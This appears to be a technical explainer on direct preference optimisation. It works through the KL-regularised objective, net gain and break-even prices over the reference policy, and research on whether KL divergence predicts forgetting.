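# Does direct preference optimisation improve on its reference policy once the KL cost is counted?

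## The reference policy, the KL divergence and how DPO uses them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. Both methods start from an existing model and have the same formal objective, which is to produce responses that people like better while keeping the model reasonably close to its starting point. Whether DPO improves on the starting model depends on how much better the responses become, how far the model moves, and how heavily one counts that movement.

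### Policies and preference pairs

A policy is a language model viewed as a distribution over whole responses. For a prompt x, it gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x), and these probabilities sum to one. Language models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The number of possible responses is finite but too large to sum over in practice. In one experiment in *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) capped responses at 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that allows about 10^249 responses of the full length.

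DPO starts from the reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a supervised fine-tuned model. To make one, developers take a model pretrained on a large body of text and train it further to imitate good responses to the kind of prompt they care about. In the original recipe, they then sample two responses to each prompt from this model and ask people which is better. For each comparison, they record the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

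Developers often reuse pairs that other models wrote. One example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4 (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). When no suitable supervised model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which narrows the gap between the reference policy and the source of the data.

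To get from choices to something that training can raise, DPO assumes that each response has a true reward r(x, y), and that rewards generate choices according to the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

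### KL divergence

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y sampled from π

Averaging the KL divergence over prompts gives a single figure for the policy. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. At one nat, a response sampled from the trained policy is, on geometric average, e (about 2.72) times as probable under that policy as under the reference.

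Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference gives A 20% and B 80%, and training moves both to 50%. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.22 nats

The KL divergence depends on which policy the samples come from. For the same two policies, sampling from the reference and putting its probabilities in the numerator gives 0.19 nats, a trivial difference from the other direction. But suppose the reference gives A one chance in a million and training raises it to 50%. The divergence is 6.2 nats when computed from the trained policy's samples, but only 0.69 from the reference's samples, because those almost never include A. The usual objective uses the divergence computed from the trained policy's samples, so measuring it requires sampling responses from that policy. This divergence increases when the trained policy begins to produce responses that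 the reference would hardly ever produce.

Papers use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. Song and colleagues call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL, while Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, calls it the forward KL, so it is safer to read the formula. It also helps to check whether a figure is per token or per response. The two can differ a hundredfold, because the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

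### The regularised objective and its optimum

Let λ be the price of KL, the reward that an evaluator charges for each nat. The regularised utility of a policy is

J(π) = expected true reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty in RLHF. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the policy's responses, which might otherwise collapse to a few high-scoring answers. Barla and colleagues add that the penalty helps the trained policy keep useful properties of the reference policy.

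The policy that maximises J has a closed form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for r and substitute the result into J. For a single prompt this gives

J(π) = λ ln Z(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

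The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy tilted towards reward. For any two responses, the log-odds under π_opt equal the log-odds under the reference plus the reward difference divided by λ. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the reference again puts 20% on A and 80% on B. At λ = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of A by e squared, raising A to 65%. At λ = 1, it multiplies them by e, raising A only to 40%. The optimal policy at λ = 1 still produces the worse response more often than the better one, because moving further from the reference would increase the KL penalty more than the expected reward.

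### From the objective to the loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, so the closed form is no direct use for training. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x, y) = λ ln[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x)

The reward is now a function of the policy that would be optimal for it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Each reward therefore contains the same term λ ln Z(x), and subtraction removes it. What remains is

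P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(λ × margin of π_opt)

where the margin of a policy is

margin = [ln π(y_w | x) − ln π(y_l | x)] − [ln π_ref(y_w | x) − ln π_ref(y_l | x)]

Cancelling Z(x) loses no useful information, because adding a term that depends only on the prompt to every reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The preference data therefore cannot determine such a term, but it isn't needed to find the optimal policy.

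The last step is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the policy under training in place of π_opt, write β for the coefficient, and choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

In principle, minimising this loss recovers π_opt without a separate reward model or any sampling during training, if there is enough data on every response and the policy is flexible enough to fit it.

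Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation holds only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which fails when the reference strongly favours the rejected one. The two-response example suggests otherwise. At λ = 1 the optimal policy gives A only 40%, but its margin is 1, and σ(1) is 73%, the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward difference of 1. The substitution needs no such condition because it is an algebraic identity. They are right to warn, though, that the loss can fall on a pair while the trained policy still favours the rejected response, because the loss measures improvement over the reference.

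### What one gradient step does

For a single pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−β × margin) × [∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x)]

The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor in front sets the size of both changes. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the factor is β/2. With β = 0.1, the factor starts at 0.05, falls to about 0.012 for a pair whose margin reaches 20, and rises to about 0.088 for a pair whose margin reaches −20. Training effort therefore goes mostly to pairs on which the policy does worse than its reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

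The DPO step acts on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. A margin of 2 can come from a preferred response that gains 2 while the rejected one stays the same, or from a preferred response that loses 3 while the rejected one loses 5. Song and colleagues cite several studies in which both responses lost probability during DPO training, so responses outside the pair must have gained it.

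### Why a low loss does not show a small KL

The reference policy appears in the DPO loss, and it is easy to conclude that minimising the loss keeps the KL in check. But the loss contains no KL term computed on the model's own samples. It compares the two policies only on the responses in the dataset. A case with three responses, one of which appears in no preference pair, makes the difference visible:

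| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) | Margin | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| First trained policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.05 nats |
| Second trained policy | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0.69 | 2.10 nats |

Both trained policies make A twice as probable as B. They have the same margin, and therefore the same loss at any β, but the second has about forty times the KL divergence of the first and assigns nearly all its probability to a response that is in none of the preference pairs.

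*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same point about gradients. Reducing the KL requires samples from the current policy, but offline methods such as DPO use a fixed set of responses, so a step that improves the offline objective does not necessarily reduce the KL. Song and colleagues tested the effect of adding the missing term by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, once with plain DPO and once with an extra KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the model. The KL was 44.9 nats with plain DPO and 27.1 with the penalty, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was slightly higher with the penalty.

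Loss values are even less informative across runs with different settings, because the loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and with β = 0.02, and doubled the learning rate for the smaller β. After six epochs the validation losses were nearly equal, at 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token, about a threefold difference. In a similar pair of runs on another preference dataset, HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed about tenfold, although that comparison rests on one random seed. On both datasets, the loss curves alone would have made very different policies look nearly identical. The losses matched less closely on a third dataset.

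### Training beta and the price of KL

The coefficient β in the DPO loss is different from the KL weight λ in the regularised objective. The developer fixes β before training, while the evaluator chooses λ and may do so after training has finished. Most papers write β for both, and the derivation above seems to justify this because its last step replaces λ with β.

Even formally, β equals the KL weight λ only by convention. People may choose less consistently than the basic Bradley-Terry model implies, in which case the chance that the first response wins is σ((r_1 − r_2) / s), with a larger s for noisier choices. Kruzhilov includes this noise scale in the derivation and obtains β = λ / s. Only the ratio λ / s can be estimated from preference data, so β = 0.1 fits λ = 0.1 with s = 1 just as well as λ = 0.2 with s = 2. The usual formulation sets s = 1, which fixes the unit of reward. An evaluator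 who measures reward in another unit, such as the score of a particular reward model, has no reason to expect that the right λ equals β. β also multiplies every gradient, so in a run of limited length it affects how far training gets as well as where it would eventually settle.

In the two-response example, suppose DPO with β = 0.5 works perfectly and raises the probability of A from 20% to 65%. Expected reward rises by 0.45 and the KL is 0.47 nats. An evaluator who also sets the penalty at 0.5 per nat deducts 0.24 and finds the trained policy clearly better. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the deduction is 0.47 and the reference policy comes out slightly ahead, even though training reached the exact minimum of its loss. Real runs also have imperfect data and optimisation, and Barla and colleagues note that further reducing the training loss can leave a model's responses worse than those of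 the model it started from.

When they introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues noted that reward alone is not enough to compare policies, because "slightly higher reward but with much higher KL is not necessarily desirable". Evaluating a DPO run therefore requires judging whether the reward it gained outweighs the divergence it added.

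## Calculating the net gain over the reference policy

Whether a DPO run was worth its KL comes down to one subtraction. The net gain of a trained policy is its regularised utility minus that of the reference:

net gain = J(π) − J(π_ref) = rise in expected true reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference has zero KL from itself, so its utility is its expected reward, and the KL penalty is subtracted only from the trained policy's expected reward. If the net gain is positive, DPO has improved on its reference. The answer depends on λ, which the evaluator has to choose on grounds outside this calculation.

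The break-even price shows how far the answer depends on that choice:

break-even price = rise in expected true reward / KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose training raises the reward by 0.6 at a KL of 3 nats. The break-even KL penalty is 0.2 per nat, so an evaluator prefers the trained policy if their penalty is below this and the reference if it is above. If the reward fell during training, the break-even penalty is negative and the reference is better at any penalty. The break-even penalty is a poor way to rank trained policies against each other because it tends to be highest for policies that have barely moved from the reference.

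### A prompt with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with true rewards of 1 and 0. The reference gives each of them 50%, and the price is 1 per nat. Training that reaches a margin m gives the better response a probability p = σ(m), so the reward rises by p − 0.5 and

KL = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At a margin of 1, p is 0.731 and the reward rises by 0.231. The KL is 0.693 − 0.229 − 0.353 = 0.111 nats, which leaves a net gain of 0.120. The same calculation at other margins gives:

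| Margin | Probability of the better response | Rise in reward | KL (nats) | Net gain at price 1 | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.122 | 0.030 | +0.092 | 4.04 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.111 | +0.120 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.328 | +0.053 | 1.16 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.424 | 0.425 | about 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.603 | −0.121 | 0.80 |
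| Certainty | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.193 | 0.72 |

True reward rises throughout the table, but the net gain peaks at a margin of 1 and is negative beyond about 2.5. Moving a small amount of probability δ from the worse response to the better one always raises the reward by δ, because the rewards differ by 1. It also raises the KL by δ times the current margin, so the first shifts add almost no KL and later ones add more and more. With a KL weight of 1, shifts beyond a margin of 1 reduce the net gain. By a margin of about 2.5 they have cancelled the gain from the earlier shifts, and beyond that the trained policy is worse than the reference policy once KL is counted.

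The last row is the policy that an evaluator would want if KL were not counted. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how, without a KL term, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response. This policy has high reward but low diversity, and it does not reflect minority preferences. In the example, the minority is the 27% of choices that Bradley-Terry gives to the worse response.

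Conversely, an algorithm can do well on the regularised objective without doing well on reward alone, as *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes for a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The best policy in the table still gives the worse response 27% of the time.

### Why the optimal policy never falls below the reference

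The optimal policy maximises J over all policies, including the reference. The reference has zero KL divergence from itself, so its J equals its expected reward, and the optimal policy's J cannot be lower than that. This holds for any reward function and any KL coefficient, and even for a poor reference, since the comparison is with the reference itself.

The size of the gain follows from the earlier expression for reward, r(x, y) = λ ln[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x). Averaging this over responses from the optimal policy gives λ × KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + λ ln Z(x). Averaging it over responses from the reference gives −λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt) + λ ln Z(x). The difference between the two averages is the rise in reward:

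rise = λ × KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt)

The first term equals the KL penalty, so the second term is the net gain. It is zero only if the two policies are identical, which happens when all the responses the reference can produce to a prompt have the same reward. In the example, the optimal policy has a margin of 1, and its rise of 0.231 splits into a penalty of 0.111 and a net gain of 0.120.

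*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves this formula for the rise and contrasts the exact result with earlier work that gave only upper bounds in terms of KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref). The sum of the two KL divergences is called the Jeffreys divergence.

### Distance from the optimal policy

Real training rarely lands exactly on the optimal policy, but the identity that came with the closed form, J(π) = λ ln Z(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_opt), covers every other policy too. It holds because the terms in π_ref cancel when one substitutes the expression for reward into J. The reference obeys the same identity, and subtracting its utility removes the constant λ ln Z(x):

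net gain = λ × [KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt) − KL(π ‖ π_opt)]

A trained policy therefore improves on the reference exactly when its KL from the optimum is smaller than the reference's. In the example, the reference is 0.120 nats from the optimum. The policy with a margin of 0.5 is 0.028 nats away, so its net gain is 0.092. At a margin of 4, training has moved the policy past the optimum to a distance of 0.241 nats, about twice the reference's, and the net gain is −0.121. With many prompts, both divergences are averages over the prompts, so a policy can have a positive average net gain and still be worse than the reference on some prompts.

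*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) derives the identity under the conditions that the policies give positive probability to the same responses and that Z and the averages are finite. The first condition matters most in practice, because if the trained policy can produce a response to which the reference gives zero probability, the KL is infinite and no finite reward can offset it.

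*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the identity to justify scoring training methods by reward minus the KL penalty, because this one number summarises the usual plot of reward against KL. The summary is sound for a fixed KL weight, but it doesn't show how the comparison changes at other weights. At a weight of 1, the reference and the trained policy with a margin of 2.5 have almost the same utility. The trained policy's utility is 0.212 higher than the reference's at a weight of 0.5, and 0.425 lower at a weight of 2.

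The identity also helps interpret theoretical guarantees for DPO and its variants. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which proposes a more cautious form of DPO, defines a policy's performance gap as the utility of a comparator policy minus the policy's own utility. If the comparator is the reference policy, the gap is the negative of the net gain. Many guarantees instead use the optimal policy as the comparator, which makes the gap λ × KL(π ‖ π_opt). A proof that this gap is at most ε establishes an improvement over the reference only if ε is smaller than the optimal policy's net gain. In the example, a bound of 0.10 would be small enough to establish an improvement, but a bound of 0.15 would not.

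That tolerance can be very small. If the two rewards differed by 0.1 instead of 1, the optimal policy's net gain would be about 0.00125, roughly a hundredth of what it was. The reference would then be so close to optimal that almost any training error could make the trained policy worse than the reference. A guarantee with a small absolute error bound may therefore be too weak to show whether DPO improved on the reference.

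### Why DPO's implicit reward cannot settle the question

Calculating the net gain requires the true reward. DPO's implicit reward, β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], is a tempting substitute because it can be computed without an outside judge. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with their paper returns it under the name "rewards".

Yamashita and colleagues show that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward when the KL penalty coefficient is β. Its net gain on that reward is therefore β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is positive for any policy that differs from the reference. With β = 1, the policy at a margin of 4 has a net gain of +1.325 on its implicit reward but −0.121 on the true reward. The net gain on the implicit reward would be positive even if training had raised the probability of the worse response.

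### A ceiling on KL

An evaluator can sometimes rule out an improvement without measuring the trained policy's reward. Suppose the rewards for any one prompt span a range of at most R. No policy can raise expected reward by more than R, so a policy whose KL charge exceeds R must have a negative net gain:

if KL(π ‖ π_ref) > R / λ, the reference is better

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the ceiling on the KL divergence is 10 nats. An evaluator who knows the reference policy's average reward can lower this ceiling by replacing R with the highest possible reward minus that average. If the reference policy averages 0.9, training can add at most 0.1, and the ceiling falls to 1 nat.

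The plain DPO run by Song and colleagues ended 44.9 nats from its reference. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that policy is worse than its reference at any KL penalty above about 0.022 per nat, however good its summaries are. This conclusion depends on the reward scale. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed upper limit, although theoretical analyses often assume one, as Barla and colleagues do. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the same run could show a net gain if rewards spanned just over 4.5. Under Bradley-Terry, a range that wide means the best response beats the worst about 99% of the time, which is quite possible when the worst response is gibberish.

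The KL coefficient has no meaning until the unit of reward is fixed. Doubling both the coefficient and every reward doubles every net gain but doesn't change its sign, the optimal policy or the ceiling.

Passing the test is weak evidence of a net gain, because the test assumes the largest possible rise in reward. In the two-response example the ceiling is 1 nat, but even a policy that always gives the same response has a KL of only 0.693 nats. Every policy in the table therefore passes, including the two that are clearly worse than the reference.

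A sharper limit is available when R / λ is small. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the rise in reward is at most a constant times the square root of the KL, provided that the reward under the reference has sub-gaussian tails (extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer). Rewards within a range R always meet this condition, and a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma supplies the constant:

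rise ≤ R × √(KL / 2)

The KL penalty grows in proportion to KL, while the bound on the reward gain grows only with the square root of KL, so the penalty exceeds the bound once KL passes R² / (2λ²). This limit is tighter than R / λ whenever R is less than 2λ. In the example it is 0.5 nats, which correctly rules out a net gain at a margin of 4 and at certainty but leaves the other rows of the table undecided.

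The same bound limits any policy's net gain to R√(KL / 2) − λ × KL, which reaches its maximum of R² / (8λ) when KL is R² / (8λ²). In the example this maximum is 0.125, so the optimal policy's 0.120 is close to the most that any pair of rewards one unit apart could yield at that λ. When λ is large relative to the range of rewards, DPO can gain little even if it works perfectly.

### What ideal DPO achieves

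DPO minimises its own loss and never computes J, so the optimum's guarantee applies only if the minimum of the loss is the optimal policy. With unlimited comparisons of the two responses in the example, 73.1% of the choices favour the better one. The average loss at margin m is then

−0.731 × ln σ(βm) − 0.269 × ln σ(−βm)

This is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.731, so βm = 1. With β = 1, the run ends at a margin of 1 and achieves the full net gain of 0.120.

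The same reasoning extends to any number of responses. Unlimited comparisons determine the reward difference for each pair, and the loss is lowest when every margin equals that difference divided by β. If the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others, these margins fix the whole policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a policy with these margins exists for any reward function if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. When β equals λ, that policy is π_opt, so ideal DPO improves on its reference by λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt), unless the reference is already optimal.

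An exact match between β and the price is more than this conclusion needs. Ideal DPO with any β produces the policy that would be optimal at a price of β, so the formula for the optimum's rise in reward applies with β in place of λ. Dividing that rise by the KL gives

break-even price of ideal DPO = β × [1 + KL(π_ref ‖ π) / KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The break-even weight on the KL cost is always higher than β, so an ideal run beats its reference at any weight up to β and at some weights above it. In the example, β = 0.25 gives a margin of 4 and a break-even weight of 0.80, more than three times β. Setting β above the weight gives up some of the available gain but cannot push an ideal run below the reference, whereas setting β far enough below the weight can.

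The result rests on four conditions, and a real run can fail at each of them:

- **Perfect data.** The choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there must be enough of them to pin down the reward of every response. Suppose people compared the two responses in the example only once. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and full optimisation drives the policy to certainty. The net gain is −0.193 if they chose the better response and −1.193 if they chose the worse one, which happens 27% of the time. Barla and colleagues trace this kind of failure to DPO treating its estimate of the reward as exact, however uncertain it is. A response that appears in no comparison is a further danger, because nothing in the data fixes its probability.
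- **An unrestricted policy.** The model must be able to represent the optimal policy. A model that cannot may settle below the reference even with unlimited data.
- **A training beta that matches the price.** β must equal λ for the best result, with both in the unit of reward that the preference model uses. At price 1, ideal DPO in the example falls below the reference once β is less than about 0.4.
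- **Full optimisation.** Training must reach the minimum of the loss. In the example, stopping early only forfeits part of the gain, because every margin between 0 and 1 has a positive net gain. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and responses, so a half-finished run may have moved probabilities that the completed run would have put back.

Yang and colleagues analyse their own variant of DPO under similar conditions, but allow for errors. Their policy class need only come close to the target, the error in their estimated preference probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, and their optimiser need only be accurate on average over the dataset. Small errors need not cancel the improvement, but they do when, together, they leave the trained policy further from the optimum than the reference was.

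## Choosing the price of a unit of KL

A DPO run that raises the true reward by 1 and ends 20 nats from its reference breaks even at a price of 0.05 per nat. At a price of 0.01, the KL cost is 0.2, and the run beats the reference by 0.8. At 0.1, the cost is 2, and the run is worse than the reference by 1. Two evaluators who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether training helped if they use different prices.

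### The training beta as the price

The obvious price to use is the β that the developer chose for training. Ideal DPO has a positive net gain at a price of β, so a run that falls below its reference at this price has failed on its own training objective. β is therefore a sensible price for judging whether training worked, but it is less convincing as a measure of what divergence costs. Developers often tune β for benchmark results, and β also affects the size of each training step, so the chosen value may be a poor guide to how much they mind the KL. Judging each run at its own β also makes runs hard to compare, since the price per nat at β = 0.01 is a tenth of the price at β = 0.1.

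An evaluator who accepts β still has to convert it to the unit of their reward. Kruzhilov's relation β = λ / s gives a price per nat of λ = β × s, where s is the noise scale of people's choices. In practice, s is the reward difference at which the better response wins 73% of comparisons. Suppose the evaluator scores responses with a reward model, and a response that scores 4 points higher wins 73% of human comparisons. Then s is 4, and a β of 0.1 becomes a price of 0.4 points per nat. The run above gains 4 points but fails after a deduction of 8, just as it did at 0.1 before the change of unit. An evaluator who forgot to convert β would deduct only 2 points and wrongly pass the run.

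Win rates need more care, because no constant factor converts them into rewards. Near 50%, a reward difference of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the win rate, so a β of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 2.5 points per nat. Near 100%, the same difference adds almost nothing. It is safer to convert win rates into reward differences first and then subtract the KL penalty.

Disagreement between people also complicates estimating the noise scale s. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person a separate Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. Suppose half the people almost always prefer a short answer and the other half a long one. The pooled choices split evenly, as though everyone were indifferent. An estimate of s from the pooled data counts this disagreement as noise, which raises the estimate and therefore the price, even though each person chose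 consistently.

### The price implied by a KL budget

Some evaluators may find it easier to decide how far a model can move than to set a price per nat. Gölz and colleagues compare alignment methods this way, requiring each to choose a policy whose KL from the reference is at most a fixed number of nats. This limit doesn't depend on the unit of reward, but it still implies a price, which is the reward gained from the last nat.

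To see why, take the policy with the highest reward within the budget. It also maximises J at some price λ. At a maximum, a small change in the policy leaves J unchanged to first order, so a small rise in reward must equal λ times the small rise in KL that comes with it. The price is therefore the slope of the best achievable reward plotted against KL. In the example with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal margin at a price of λ is 1/λ, which gives:

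| KL budget (nats) | Price implied by the budget | Break-even price of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.111 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| 0.328 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 0.603 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A tighter KL budget implies a higher price per unit of KL. As with ideal DPO, the break-even price is always higher than this implied price, so the best policy for a given budget improves on its reference policy even after the KL cost is counted at the implied price.

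If the price is estimated from the final slope of the run under test, any run whose reward rises ever more slowly with KL will show a net gain. Suppose the reward had risen by 0.96 at 18 nats and by 1 at 20 nats. Each of the last two nats added 0.02, and at that price the KL cost is 0.4, which leaves a net gain of 0.6. For the comparison to be a real test, the slope has to come from elsewhere, such as the best curve of reward against KL that any method has achieved on the same prompts.

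Someone also has to choose the KL budget, and a strict limit of 20 nats puts no penalty on a policy at 19.9 nats but rules out one at 20.1. A developer who chooses that limit because earlier models got worse beyond it is trying to avoid the damage, and could price the damage instead.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

The damage researchers have studied most is forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training. If each nat of KL lowered scores on tests of those abilities by a fixed number of points, an evaluator could decide how much reward a point is worth and multiply the two numbers to get the penalty per nat.

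Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make the strongest case that KL predicts forgetting well. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. The language model runs used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use and then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. Because such runs take a lot of compute, they also ran a small experiment with a three-layer network. They trained it to classify digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

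In the small experiment, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting across both training methods. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would minimise the KL. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with, whichever algorithm produced it. The curve explained 71% of the variance in forgetting for the language models.

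Their main measure was KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite direction to the KL in the regularised utility. The direction used in DPO's objective did nearly as well in the small experiment, at 93%. The damage from a nat can also vary with distance under a quadratic curve, whereas λ is the same for every nat.

Later tests found a weaker relationship. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained small Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the drop in accuracy on other tasks. The correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variance. Dividing each drop by its KL gives the damage per nat that an evaluator would need for setting a price. These are four of their results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct:

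| Training | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Drop on other tasks (points) | Drop per unit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, general knowledge, on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 4.7 |
| Supervised, instruction following, on its own correct answers | 25.0 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| Supervised, arithmetic, on a larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 | 0.035 |
| Reinforcement learning, arithmetic | 34.9 | 0.9 | 0.026 |

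The damage per unit of KL differs about 180-fold between the first row and the last, so a price estimated from one kind of training could be badly wrong for another.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL and forgetting on two models that learned new facts from documents. With synthetic news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so even one as strong as 0.55 could easily arise by chance, and these results are weak evidence either way.

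In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterexample. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues, also on science questions. Their reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL from the original than their supervised model, yet it kept more of its earlier abilities. The result comes from one model on one task, and they began the reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the two training methods were not separate.

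One likely reason for the mixed results is that these studies often measure KL on prompts from the new task, while forgetting shows up on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that handle both images and text on five reasoning tasks in sequence, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled response against others to the same prompt. GRPO's usual KL term, computed on prompts from the current task, slowed learning without preventing forgetting. They also prove that the change in the average score on an old task obeys the same square-root bound as the rise in reward, R × √(KL / 2), where R is the range of possible scores and the KL is between the old and new policies over whole responses to the old task's prompts. If scores run from 0 to 1 and this KL is 0.02 nats,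 the average score can fall by at most 0.1. Once the KL reaches 2 nats, the bound covers the whole range and guarantees nothing. DPO runs can end tens of nats from their reference, so the bound is useful only when the model has barely moved on the old task's prompts. Anyone evaluating DPO who cares about forgetting should at least measure KL on prompts that use the abilities they want to keep, as well as on prompts like those in the preference data.

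None of these experiments used DPO. The closest comparison, by Shenfeld and colleagues, included SimPO, an offline preference method like DPO but without a reference policy in its loss. Like supervised fine-tuning, SimPO had a much larger KL than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy on the new task.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured forgetting after DPO but did not test whether KL predicted it. They trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. DPO caused milder forgetting than supervised instruction tuning, and applying it after instruction tuning recovered some of what the model had lost. A price based on supervised fine-tuning may therefore be too high for DPO.

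The evidence for putting some price on KL is stronger than the evidence for any particular price. Where an evaluator can test abilities directly, it is better to subtract the measured losses and apply the KL price only to untested abilities, because counting both in full would count the same damage twice.

### Lost diversity and unreliable rewards

KL is an even rougher guide to lost diversity. If the reference gives a short answer 10% of the time and the trained policy always gives it, the policy has lost all diversity at a KL of only 2.3 nats. Another policy might spread its probability evenly over a thousand answers that each had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference. Its KL is 6.9 nats, although it still gives a thousand different answers. An evaluator who cares about variety can sample several responses to each prompt and measure how much they differ.

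A KL charge can also account for the risk that the model exploits errors in the reward estimate, which Barla and colleagues warn about. Whether this risk justifies a charge depends on how the evaluator measures the reward. If trusted judges score the trained policy's own responses, bad responses already lower the measured reward, so adding a charge would count them twice.

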